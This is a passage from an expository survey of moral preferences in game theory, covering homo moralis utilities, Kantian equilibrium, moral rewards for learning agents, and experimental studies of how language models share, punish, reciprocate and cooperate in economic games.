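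Utilities can formally account for most of the effects of intention, betrayal and wording. Each end point of a game tree has exactly one path leading to it, so a modeller can lower B's utility at the end point where A trusted B and B kept everything. The description of an end point can also include the offers the proposer passed over, which action was passive, and what the instructions called it. A modeller may be able to include beliefs too, since Rabin mentions a proposal by Van Kolpin to treat the choice of beliefs as an extra part of each player's strategy. Not all the critics reject utility. Capraro and colleagues say that maximising expected utility is not the problem, and Falk and colleagues object to defining utility by consequences alone, regardless of which alternatives were available.

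But the reply makes the theory much less useful for prediction. Inequity aversion predicted a single rejection rate for the 8–2 offer, so the experiment could show it was wrong. If each set of alternatives creates a new outcome with its own utility, the theory fits the observed rates of 44% and 9%, but it would have fitted the reverse equally well. To predict anything, it needs a further rule for which differences matter and by how much. Rabin's kindness score and the intention factor are such rules, so a modeller who accepts the reply still has to choose between them.

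Findings from one game also become harder to apply to another. An estimate of α from the ultimatum game yields predictions for the public goods game, and Hughes and colleagues could apply the same formula to Clean Up. But the utility of getting 2 when 5–5 was available doesn't determine the utility of getting 3 when 6–6 was available, unless a rule connects them. Learning agents also need a reward that can be calculated from what the environment records, and a simulation records who ate which apple but not what one agent expected another to do.

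Some cases in this section are easier than others to handle with a richer description of the game. In the runaway-train case, a modeller can mark the passive action before solving anything, once people agree on the default. Names are just as easy to add, but a game with reworded instructions then counts as a new game. Betrayal is harder to add because whether B has betrayed A or merely failed to share a lucky gain depends on whether A knowingly took a risk, and so on what A expected B to do. Solving the game is supposed to determine those expectations. A theorist can write the penalty for betrayal into the final payoffs only after working out what the players expected, which is close to what Conitzer and colleagues claimed.

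## Moral rules and the question of what would happen if everyone did the same

A trustee deciding whether to keep the money can try to work out what the investor expected, but that takes a lot of effort. The trustee can also ask what would happen if everybody acted this way, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a rule they could want to become a universal law. Economists have turned a simplified version of this idea into a utility function and into a type of equilibrium.

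### Weighing the payoff if the partner did the same

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced the utility function in 2013 and called an agent that has it *homo moralis*. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against a partner who plays y. The agent's utility is

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The first term is the payoff the agent gets, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ, the degree of morality, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a purely Kantian one. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that κ describes the agent's preferences, not a belief that others will copy it.

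In the giving game, the agent's utilities are:

| | Partner gives | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives** | 2 | 3κ − 1 |
| **Agent refuses** | 3 − 3κ | 0 |

Giving raises the agent's utility by 3κ − 1 whatever the partner does, so the agent gives when κ is above 1/3, even to a partner that never gives. An altruist likewise gives when its weight on the partner's payoff is above 1/3, so the giving game can't distinguish the two kinds of agent.

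An altruist and *homo moralis* can act differently when one agent's act makes no difference by itself. Suppose 100 people fish in a lake that can sustain ten extra catches but not fifty. An altruist who knows that the others will hold back can take an extra catch, because it harms nobody. With more than two agents, *homo moralis* evaluates a strategy as if each of the others would switch to it with probability κ. At κ = 1/2, that means about fifty extra catches and an empty lake, so it holds back.

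What would happen if everyone did the same also depends on the surrounding rules. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, a moral consumer buys a polluting good only if its benefit to them, minus the price, exceeds κ times the environmental cost. But if a binding cap fixes total emissions, extra purchases by everyone would raise the price of emission permits and leave emissions unchanged. Under a tight enough cap, a moral consumer who knows about it can behave like a selfish one. Someone who follows the rule "don't buy polluting goods" would abstain with or without a cap.

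Asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives an agent little guidance on how to divide a gain. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be the proposer or the responder in an ultimatum game over 10. If everyone offered 2 and accepted it, the agent would average 5, the same as if everyone offered 5. For any κ below 1, its actual payoff breaks the tie, so it offers as little as it expects the other to accept, and it gains nothing by rejecting a low offer. In the trust game, an agent with κ above 1/3 sends its 1 even if it expects nothing back, because the pair earns more when everyone sends. As trustee it keeps the whole 3, since universal repayment would only move money between the two roles. *Homo moralis* preferences can therefore lead an agent to help produce a gain, but they give it no reason to return a favor or divide the gain fairly.

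### Where the weight could come from

Alger and Weibull also asked which preferences would survive evolution if agents could not see one another's preferences. According to the summary in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020), evolution favours the *homo moralis* whose κ equals the assortativity of the matching, which measures how much more often similar agents meet than they would by chance.

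Suppose givers in the giving game are more likely than refusers to meet a giver, by a difference of σ in probability. A giver then loses 1 per round but receives the gift of 3 more often, so it earns 3σ − 1 more than a refuser on average. Givers do better when σ is above 1/3, and an agent with κ = σ gives in exactly those populations. If agents meet completely at random, σ is 0 and evolution favours selfishness. The result explains how a moral preference could survive, but it gives a designer no reason to think that σ is the morally right value for κ.

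### A published remark that doesn't hold

Istrate also reports, citing Alger and Weibull, that *homo moralis* acts like a selfish agent in the prisoner's dilemma and in all constant-sum games unless κ is exactly 1. For the prisoner's dilemma, this contradicts the calculation above. In the general notation, the agent cooperates with a cooperator under the first of these conditions and with a defector under the second:

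$$\kappa > \frac{T-R}{T-P}, \qquad \kappa > \frac{P-S}{R-S}$$

Both fractions are below 1 in every prisoner's dilemma, because R is greater than P. Both equal 1/3 in the giving game. In the example that Istrate prints, both equal 1/2, so any κ above 1/2 produces cooperation.

The remark is correct for symmetric constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players act alike in such a game, each gets half the total whatever they do, so the κ term can't affect the choice.

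When the two fractions differ, the agent can defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has T = 80, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 20, and κ = 0.2. Against a cooperator, the agent values cooperating at 65 and defecting at 69, so it defects. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 29 and defecting at 25, so it cooperates.

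Istrate used the remark to motivate a replacement, an agent that abandons its Kantian action only if its payoff from doing so is more than λ times what each agent would get if everyone took that action. This agent has the same flaw in the giving game. If λ is below 1.5, it refuses to give to a giver, because the payoff from refusing is 3, which is more than 2λ, but it still gives to a refuser.

### Kantian equilibrium

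Alger and Weibull changed the agent's utility and kept the ordinary Nash equilibrium, whereas the economist John Roemer kept utility selfish and changed the equilibrium. In a Kantian equilibrium, no agent would gain if *everyone* changed in the same way. Mutual giving meets this condition and mutual refusal does not, because each agent gets 2 when both give and 0 when both refuse. A Kantian agent ignores what its partner actually does, so it gives even to a partner that refuses.

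"In the same way" can mean several things. Suppose gifts can be any size up to 1, and A gives 1 while B gives 0.5, so that A ends with 0.5 and B with 2.5. In one of Roemer's versions, agents imagine everyone scaling their gifts by the same proportion. Neither agent would want all gifts to shrink, and A can't give more than 1, so this arrangement is a Kantian equilibrium. Its payoffs are the same as in the unequal arrangement that the folk theorem allowed.

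In other games, acting alike is a mistake. Istrate discusses a puzzle from the writer Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people may each send in their name, and someone wins a prize only if theirs is the only name sent. If all send or none send, nobody wins. Without communication, the best common rule is for each person to send with probability 1/20, which gives each about a 1.9% chance of winning and leaves the prize unclaimed 62% of the time. In Istrate's solution, everyone announces a random number and the sum determines who sends, so the agents follow the same program but take different actions. Each person then has a 5% chance of winning, and somebody always wins.

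Istrate could extend this idea only to a class of roughly symmetric games and suspects that no practical general version exists. When agents have different options, it isn't clear what would count as doing the same. Finding the best common randomised rule is also computationally intractable in general, even for two players. If two agents choose different but equally good rules, both agents may do badly.

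The philosopher Jon Elster objected that Kantian reasoning is magical thinking, because people who use it act as if their choice could determine what others do. Fosgerau and Weibull's distinction between preference and belief answers this objection for *homo moralis*. The objection is harder to answer for an agent that gives because it thinks its giving will make the other agent give.

### Moral rewards for learning agents

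Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built several moral theories into learning agents and trained the agents in pairs. Each moral agent learned from a moral reward instead of its own payoff from the game. In the formulas, R_M is the moral agent's material payoff, R_O is its opponent's, and ξ is 5.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
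|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $R_M + R_O$ |
| Rule-based (deontological) | $-\xi$ for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | $1-\frac{\lvert R_M-R_O\rvert}{R_M+R_O}$ |
| Kindness | $\xi$ for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | the average of the equality reward and a kindness reward scaled to 1 |

Tennant and colleagues class equality and kindness as virtues. The equality reward is related to inequity aversion, but it does not reward the agent for its own payoff. It also needs positive payoffs. If both players in the giving game refuse to give, calculating the reward would require dividing 0 by 0.

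Their prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem, because mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. The agents were simple Q-learners that saw only the previous pair of moves. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The pairs ended as follows:

| Pairing | Result at the end of training |
|---|---|
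| Any two of utilitarian, rule-based, kindness and mixed | Mutual cooperation in every run |
| Selfish with any of those four | The selfish agent exploits the other in every run |
| Selfish with equality | Mutual defection in every run |
| Equality with equality | Mutual defection in half of the runs |
| Equality with any of the four cooperative types | The equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

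Mutual defection gives both players the same payoff, so the equality agent receives the full reward of 1, as it does for mutual cooperation. This protected it from the selfish agent but left pairs of equality agents stuck in mutual defection, the worse outcome. The reward doesn't explain why the agent also exploited cooperative partners, since one-sided defection earns it only 0.4. Tennant and colleagues attribute the exploitation to slow learning, and longer training gradually made the agent cooperative.

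The mixed agent was almost indistinguishable from the kindness agent. Against a defector, it earns 0.7 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting, so its concern for equality is too weak to make it defect.

The rule-based agent let the selfish agent exploit it, although it could have learned tit for tat without any penalty. Its rule forbids defecting on a cooperator but doesn't cover how to treat a defector. Nothing in its reward favours being exploited over retaliating, so the outcome probably depends on how the learning program breaks ties. A designer who wants an agent to retaliate would have to write that into the rule. Tennant and colleagues leave norms of punishment for later work.

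They also trained the agents in Stag Hunt and in Chicken (which they call the Volunteer's Dilemma). Selfish agents cooperated with the four cooperative types in over 55% of Stag Hunt runs and over 40% of Chicken runs. These figures seem to reflect unfinished learning as well as incentives. In their Stag Hunt, an agent facing a constant cooperator earns a payoff of 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so a selfish agent that had finished learning would never defect against one. The selfish agents still did so in up to 43% of runs.

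### Training language models on moral rewards

The same researchers later applied two of these rewards to a language model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), they fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the payoffs and the opponent's last move but labeled the options "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had learned about the game in earlier training. The model trained mostly against tit for tat.

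The model learned to defect when its reward was the game's own payoffs. Under the rule-based reward, it almost stopped defecting against cooperators, and under the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate. Another model received selfish rewards for half of its training and moral rewards for the other half. It unlearned some of its selfish behavior during training, and in later tests it played much like the models that had received only moral rewards.

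Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, using new action names and an opponent that moved at random. The model trained on the rule transferred well. It mostly defected after a defection but almost never after cooperation, which is close to tit for tat. The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated, even in a game where the total payoff is highest when both players choose the action labelled as defection. It had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, because cooperating also maximises the total in the training game and the reward therefore didn't distinguish between the two.

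Some of the transfer may come from learned associations with the action names. Swapping the meanings of "action1" and "action2" changed the model's behaviour because it couldn't reason correctly about the names after the swap. The trained models also tended to repeat their learned pattern in response to unrelated prompts that used those names.

The rule has a practical advantage, because checking it requires only the opponent's previous move. A utilitarian reward requires both agents' payoffs, which a developer often can't see.

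In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) started from utility functions instead. They solved versions of the prisoner's dilemma, trust game and ultimatum game for a selfish agent and for *homo moralis*. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting strategies and the reasoning behind them, producing a "rational" model and a "moral" one. Both behaved more consistently in those games than the original model, which cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. For comparison, the researchers cite an estimate of κ for human subjects of only 0.10, from a model that also allows for inequity aversion. A κ that low would not, on its own, make anyone give in the giving game.

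When tested outside the training games with questions about self-driving cars, both models gave answers that favoured saving the larger number of lives. The rational model's answers showed less willingness to buy such a car when the scenario put its own family at risk, while the moral model's answers stayed the same.

The results in a pricing game between two sellers are harder to interpret. When the prompt encouraged collusion, every model priced above the competitive level, with the moral model lowest and the original GPT-4o highest. When the prompt encouraged competition, the moral model priced well below the competitive level. Lu and colleagues treat this as evidence that moral preferences may favour competition. But a seller that considers what would happen if both sellers charged its price would find that joint profit is highest at the monopoly price. If payoff means profit, a positive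 κ should therefore push prices up, so the moral model's low prices don't follow from the utility function that Lu and colleagues wanted to instil, at least when that function counts only the sellers. The model may have taken customers into account as well, or it may have learned a general idea of moral conduct instead of the formula.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) moved from games to written dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics. Another language model had decided which action each theory recommends. Each copy earned a reward for choosing the action its theory recommends and a smaller reward for using the theory's vocabulary. Each trained on 119 dilemmas and was tested on 50 new ones with no theory named in the prompt.

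Their alignment score compares how well a model's choices fit the three theories, with the three scores adding up to 1. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score started at 0.586 and fell during training. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue, so there was little to gain. That explanation seems incomplete, since 0.586 leaves plenty of room to improve. The gains are also somewhat inflated, because An and Du report the best score each copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training.

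### Asking the question in a prompt

A developer can also ask a model directly what would happen if everyone did the same, with no further training. Piatti and colleagues did this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), using a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, but the lake is lost if the stock falls too low. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each.

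Many groups of agents caught all the fish in the lake. The fish lasted longer when the researchers told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a certain amount. This fits the idea that asking what would happen if everyone did the same helps to protect a commons. But the added sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate, so some of them may have needed help with the calculation more than with the moral reasoning.

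### Virtue as a lasting disposition

An and Du's virtue model earned reward for choosing the action that a virtuous person would supposedly choose. Many philosophers would object that virtue is a settled tendency, such as a generous person's tendency to give when giving is appropriate, and that no single choice can show it.

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) make a similar criticism of machine ethics in general. They argue that rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations, and that an agent can follow them without forming any lasting habit. They also argue that combining several values into a single reward hides the trade-offs between them and encourages the agent to exploit flaws in the measure. They propose treating virtues as features of an agent's whole policy that persist when its partners or incentives change.

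One method Ghasemi and Crowley discuss subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when its action probabilities move away from those of a "virtuous" template. In an earlier experiment based on a role-playing game, a larger penalty made the agent choose the honest action more often. But someone has to write the template, which they acknowledge is hard for complicated tasks.

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) represents virtues as dispositions inside the agent. The agents live on an island and cross bridges to find food. They can ask one another where the food is, beg for food, or call for help if they fall into the water. Each agent has a value between −1 and +1 for honesty, generosity and courage. For generosity, −1 is selfishness, +1 is selflessness, and the virtue is a mean between them, as in Aristotle. An agent that shares when it has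 plenty can save a beggar from starving, but one that always shares may starve. The agents adjust these dispositions according to whether their actions bring them closer to a goal, such as earning praise and avoiding blame.

Stenseke reports that the agents learned to handle the cooperation problems, but they still learned from a reward. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing ethical guidance to a single number, and suggest that the need to do so may be a limit of the method.

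One objection to the case for virtue is that nobody can tell whether an agent has a disposition without a measurable test. Ghasemi and Crowley accept this and propose two tests, which they don't run: swapping the agent's partner and reversing its incentives. Suppose an agent has learned to give in every round against tit for tat. If an unconditional giver replaces that partner, a selfish agent that learns will stop giving, while one trained on the rule against defecting on a cooperator should continue. If the cost of a gift then rises from 1 to 2, an altruist that weights the other's payoff at 1/2 will stop giving, while an agent rewarded only for kindness will continue.

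The agent that keeps cooperating is not clearly the more virtuous one. The utilitarian language model would have passed a simple test of stability, because it cooperated whatever its opponent did and whatever the payoffs were, but it did so even when cooperating made both players worse off. A generous person stops giving when the gift would do harm. A test of virtue therefore has to specify in advance which changes should alter the agent's behaviour, and that requires a view about what generosity is.

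## What language-model agents do in fairness and giving games

Most of the learning agents discussed so far either had a moral term in their reward or learned only from the game's payoffs. A language model starts with what it learned from human writing, so its choices give some evidence on whether notions such as fairness appear without a moral objective written for the game.

The test is imperfect because a model that nobody has trained on these games may still have learned from its developer, and not only from human writing, that sharing is the approved answer. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared versions of the open model family Qwen 2.5 with and without this post-training in a public goods game.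 The versions without it contributed less, both in the first round and in the last five rounds, where the gap was about 8% of the endowment. The paper is a working draft about one model family.

### Sharing, punishing and repaying

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and DeepSeek-V3. In the basic version, the model had $10 to divide with another participant. They worded the request in ten neutral ways and ran each wording ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas human dictators give away about 28% on average. When a model split the money unequally, it tended to give more than half, as Grok, Gemini and Llama 3 70B often did. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which more often kept the larger share.

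An equal split in the dictator game looks more like inequity aversion than altruism, since a dictator who put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff would give nothing or everything. But unlike a human dictator, a model never receives the money, so it may simply be describing a reasonable division.

Costly punishment shows whether a model will also enforce fairness. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each participant had 10 points and saw how one player had divided 30 points with another. The participant could give up between 0 and 9 of their own points to reduce the divider's points to zero.

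People punished more often as the division became more unequal and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment also rose sharply when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. Cost affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

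Inequity aversion can't easily produce that jump. For an observer with 10 points, changing the split from 15–15 to 16–14 raises the utility gained from punishing by only half the envy weight α, which is half a point when α = 1. The models acted more as if they were following a rule against unequal splits than weighing payoff gaps.

Liu and colleagues also asked some groups of participants, but not others, to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. Asking this made punishment more likely. Compared with people, the effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and both DeepSeek models, and about the same in o3-mini. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to guide their choices. A simpler possible explanation is that asking about feelings suggests that the division is something to react to.

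The evidence on repaying trust is less direct. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. Each model saw five past trust games and predicted what fraction of the tripled money the next trustee would return. The researchers used the prediction to generate five new games, showed those to the model, and repeated this 30 times. The initial examples gradually lose their influence, so the predictions settle around the model's prior expectation.

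Human trustees return 37.2% of what they receive on average, or about 1.1 for every 1 the investor sent. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human distribution, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were lower. The expectations of Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two separate peaks. But these are forecasts of what other trustees do, and a model could accurately predict betrayal without being inclined to it.

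In a separate check, GPT-4.1 saw one earlier game and then decided how much to return. Yan and colleagues predicted its decisions by combining that game with the expectations they had measured, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned. Predictions that started with no expectations did almost as well, at 0.79. GPT-4.1 seems to have returned roughly what the example showed, which fits conformity to a local norm at least as well as it fits a sense of obligation.

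### The same game with other numbers and names

If a model has a stable notion of fairness, irrelevant changes to the game shouldn't affect its choices. Einwiller and colleagues varied the amount of money, the unit, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's request). Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an equal split in nearly all cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people become less generous. Short system prompts made little difference, but the long one from DeepSeek's own product made several models more generous.

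In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models each play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The penalties were 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers multiplied all four numbers by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this scaling makes no difference to the game. They also told each player "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and used five languages, for 10,000 games in total.

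The middle columns of this table give the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The last two columns give the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the instruction was "cooperative" instead of "selfish".

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", factors up to 0.1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
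| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 mostly defected more when the penalties were tiny, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a fixed moral concern. Agents with a moral motive could still be somewhat sensitive to scale. Rabin's agents, for example, put a fixed value on returning kindness, so they become more selfish as the stakes rise.

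Stranger still, Qwen and Grok cooperated less at every scale when the prompt gave them a cooperative persona. Han and colleagues say they can't tell why from their data. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. That couldn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed direction when only the numbers changed.

Within each model, the gap between the lowest and highest rates was also about twice as large in some languages as in others. However, the Chinese and Arabic prompts told players to maximise a reward even though the payoffs were penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

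### Adding a moral reason to cooperate

Changing the story around a game can add moral stakes. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) introduced MoralSim, a test that places a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game in one of three business settings. In the first, two partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully. In the second, two AI companies choose whether to violate users' privacy, and in the third, two manufacturers choose whether to pollute. In each setting, defecting breaks a promise or harms outsiders. The test also includes a neutral version without these stories.

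Nine models played against one partner that always cooperated and another that always defected. In half of the conditions, the game ended early if the model earned too little. All nine cooperated more in the moral settings:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
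| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Backmann and colleagues call these rates morality scores, but a higher score isn't always better. Because half of the partners always defected, an agent playing tit for tat would score only a little over 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3% by cooperating largely regardless of what its partner did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its partner's last move about 76% of the time, more than any other model, so its lower score partly reflects reciprocity. Polluting lowers an agent's score even when its partner pollutes too, so the scoring assumes a moral judgment that a partner's pollution doesn't excuse one's own.

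For most models, cooperation was highest in the contract setting, where defection harms only the partner, and lowest in the privacy setting, where it harms users outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treat a business partner better than a competitor. The contract also contains an explicit promise, which may influence the models more than harm to outsiders does. The threat of early termination lowered cooperation in all nine models.

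Rewording the story three ways in each of two set-ups changed the average cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.8 percentage points. This was a small check on two models, but the result makes it unlikely that the moral settings worked merely through a few loaded words, like the labels in the experiments that Capraro and colleagues reviewed.

### Developers and generations

The largest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers, including several released in 2026. The models played 38 games, mostly over ten rounds, with options labelled by random letters. They performed similarly in coordination games and auctions, but their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

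Anthropic's four larger models each cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8% (Gemini 3). The rate for OpenAI's mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5), although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A company that replaced its negotiating agent with the next version could therefore change the agent's behavior considerably without intending to.

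Some of the differences between models come from the study's design. Nine larger models played only against programmed strategies, once per condition, while the other sixteen, most of them cheaper, also played one another. A model that met more defectors had more reason to retaliate. But that can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, which was already there in the first round, before either had seen an opponent's move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at least 99% of the time in that round, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

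The last round should distinguish altruists from selfish agents. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, as a selfish agent would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not reason about the end of the game.

Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more when a public goods game had no fixed end than when it had one, yet didn't defect when told it was the last round. They seemed to respond to the type of game without working out what the last round implied. Continued giving in the last round is good evidence of altruism only if the agent understands that nothing comes after it.

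The same model can also cooperate at very different rates in two studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games, but in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025). Retaliation can't explain this difference either, since Gemini's cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5% in any round of Affonso's games. The two studies used different payoffs, wording and numbers of rounds. A cooperation rate can be useful without being a fixed trait of the model, but it has to be reported with a description of the game.

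### Answering the partner or repeating oneself

Han and colleagues also measured how far each model reciprocates, using four probabilities. For example, p_CD is the chance that a model cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The model's own move always comes first. From these they derived two measures, which in full are:

$$\text{reciprocity} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{CC}-p_{CD})+(p_{DC}-p_{DD})\right]$$

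$$\text{persistence} = \tfrac12\left[(p_{CC}-p_{DC})+(p_{CD}-p_{DD})\right]$$

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the model's next move when the model's own last move stays the same. Persistence is the effect of the model's own last move when the partner's stays the same. Tit for tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. In all five models, persistence was greater than reciprocity, narrowly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by a wide margin for the others. Reciprocity was positive in four of them and negative in Qwen3 235B, which was less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

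A common shortcut hides this. Researchers often look only at rounds in which the two players did different things and compute p_CD − p_DC. Tit for tat scores −1, so a positive score seems to mean that an agent rewards defection. But subtracting the two formulas shows that p_CD − p_DC is exactly persistence minus reciprocity. Suppose a model has these probabilities:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
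|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperated** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Model defected** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The partner's cooperation raises the model's own cooperation by 0.3 in both rows, so the model's reciprocity is 0.3. Its persistence is 0.5. The shortcut gives only persistence minus reciprocity, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which makes the model look anti-reciprocal.

However, high persistence doesn't prove that a model's last move affects its next one. Suppose half of the players cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, regardless of what happened before. In the pooled data, players cooperate 82% of the time after cooperating and 18% after defecting. Han and colleagues gave each player one persona for the whole game, and the persona made a huge difference for some models. Pooling the personas could therefore produce much of the persistence, especially in Qwen.

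Affonso's figures have the opposite weakness, because they don't hold the model's own last move fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, which looks like tit for tat. But an agent that merely tends to repeat itself will also look reciprocal against a tit-for-tat partner, because that partner's last move copies the agent's move from the round before. Repetition is an unlikely explanation here, since Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and must have switched to defection to reach the 4.5% rate.

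The same two rates could explain the model's cooperation in the last round. It cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, as it would have if it had kept to those rates and about 60% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. Its decline in cooperation from the first round may therefore be only a response to defectors.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, used a cleaner measure, p_CC − p_CD, which compares only rounds where the model itself had cooperated. They tested small open models over 30 rounds against the extortionate and generous strategies that Press and Dyson's work made famous. Models with ordinary instruction training, such as Llama 3.1 8B, often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and contrast it with people, who punish extortion. Always cooperating is the best reply to an extortioner that never changes, so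 this isn't necessarily bad play. But it suggests that these models don't accept losses to resist unfair terms.

### Whether reasoning makes models less generous

Li and Shirado compared three models with versions that reason step by step before answering. Each played each game 100 times, and every game had only one round.

| Game | GPT-4o, then o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-V3, then R1 |
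|---|---|---|---|
| Share given in the dictator game | 49.6%, 42.0% | 47.3%, 29.7% | 48.8%, 27.6% |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 95%, 16% | 96%, 3% | 3%, 0% |
| Contribution in the public goods game | 96%, 20% | 100%, 2% | 23%, 0% |

Reasoning also reduced most kinds of punishment. When one player treated another badly, GPT-4o, as an onlooker, paid to punish in 98% of cases and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek was partly an exception, because R1 punished less than V3 as a victim but more as an onlooker or as a responder in the ultimatum game.

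A reasoning model and its counterpart may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason through the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% when it answered directly to 33% when it reasoned in 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest. The reasoning may therefore have introduced a selfish aim that the game's instructions did not state. If so, the experiment shows what steps GPT-4o lists for thinking carefully about such a game, but not that careful thought leads to selfishness.

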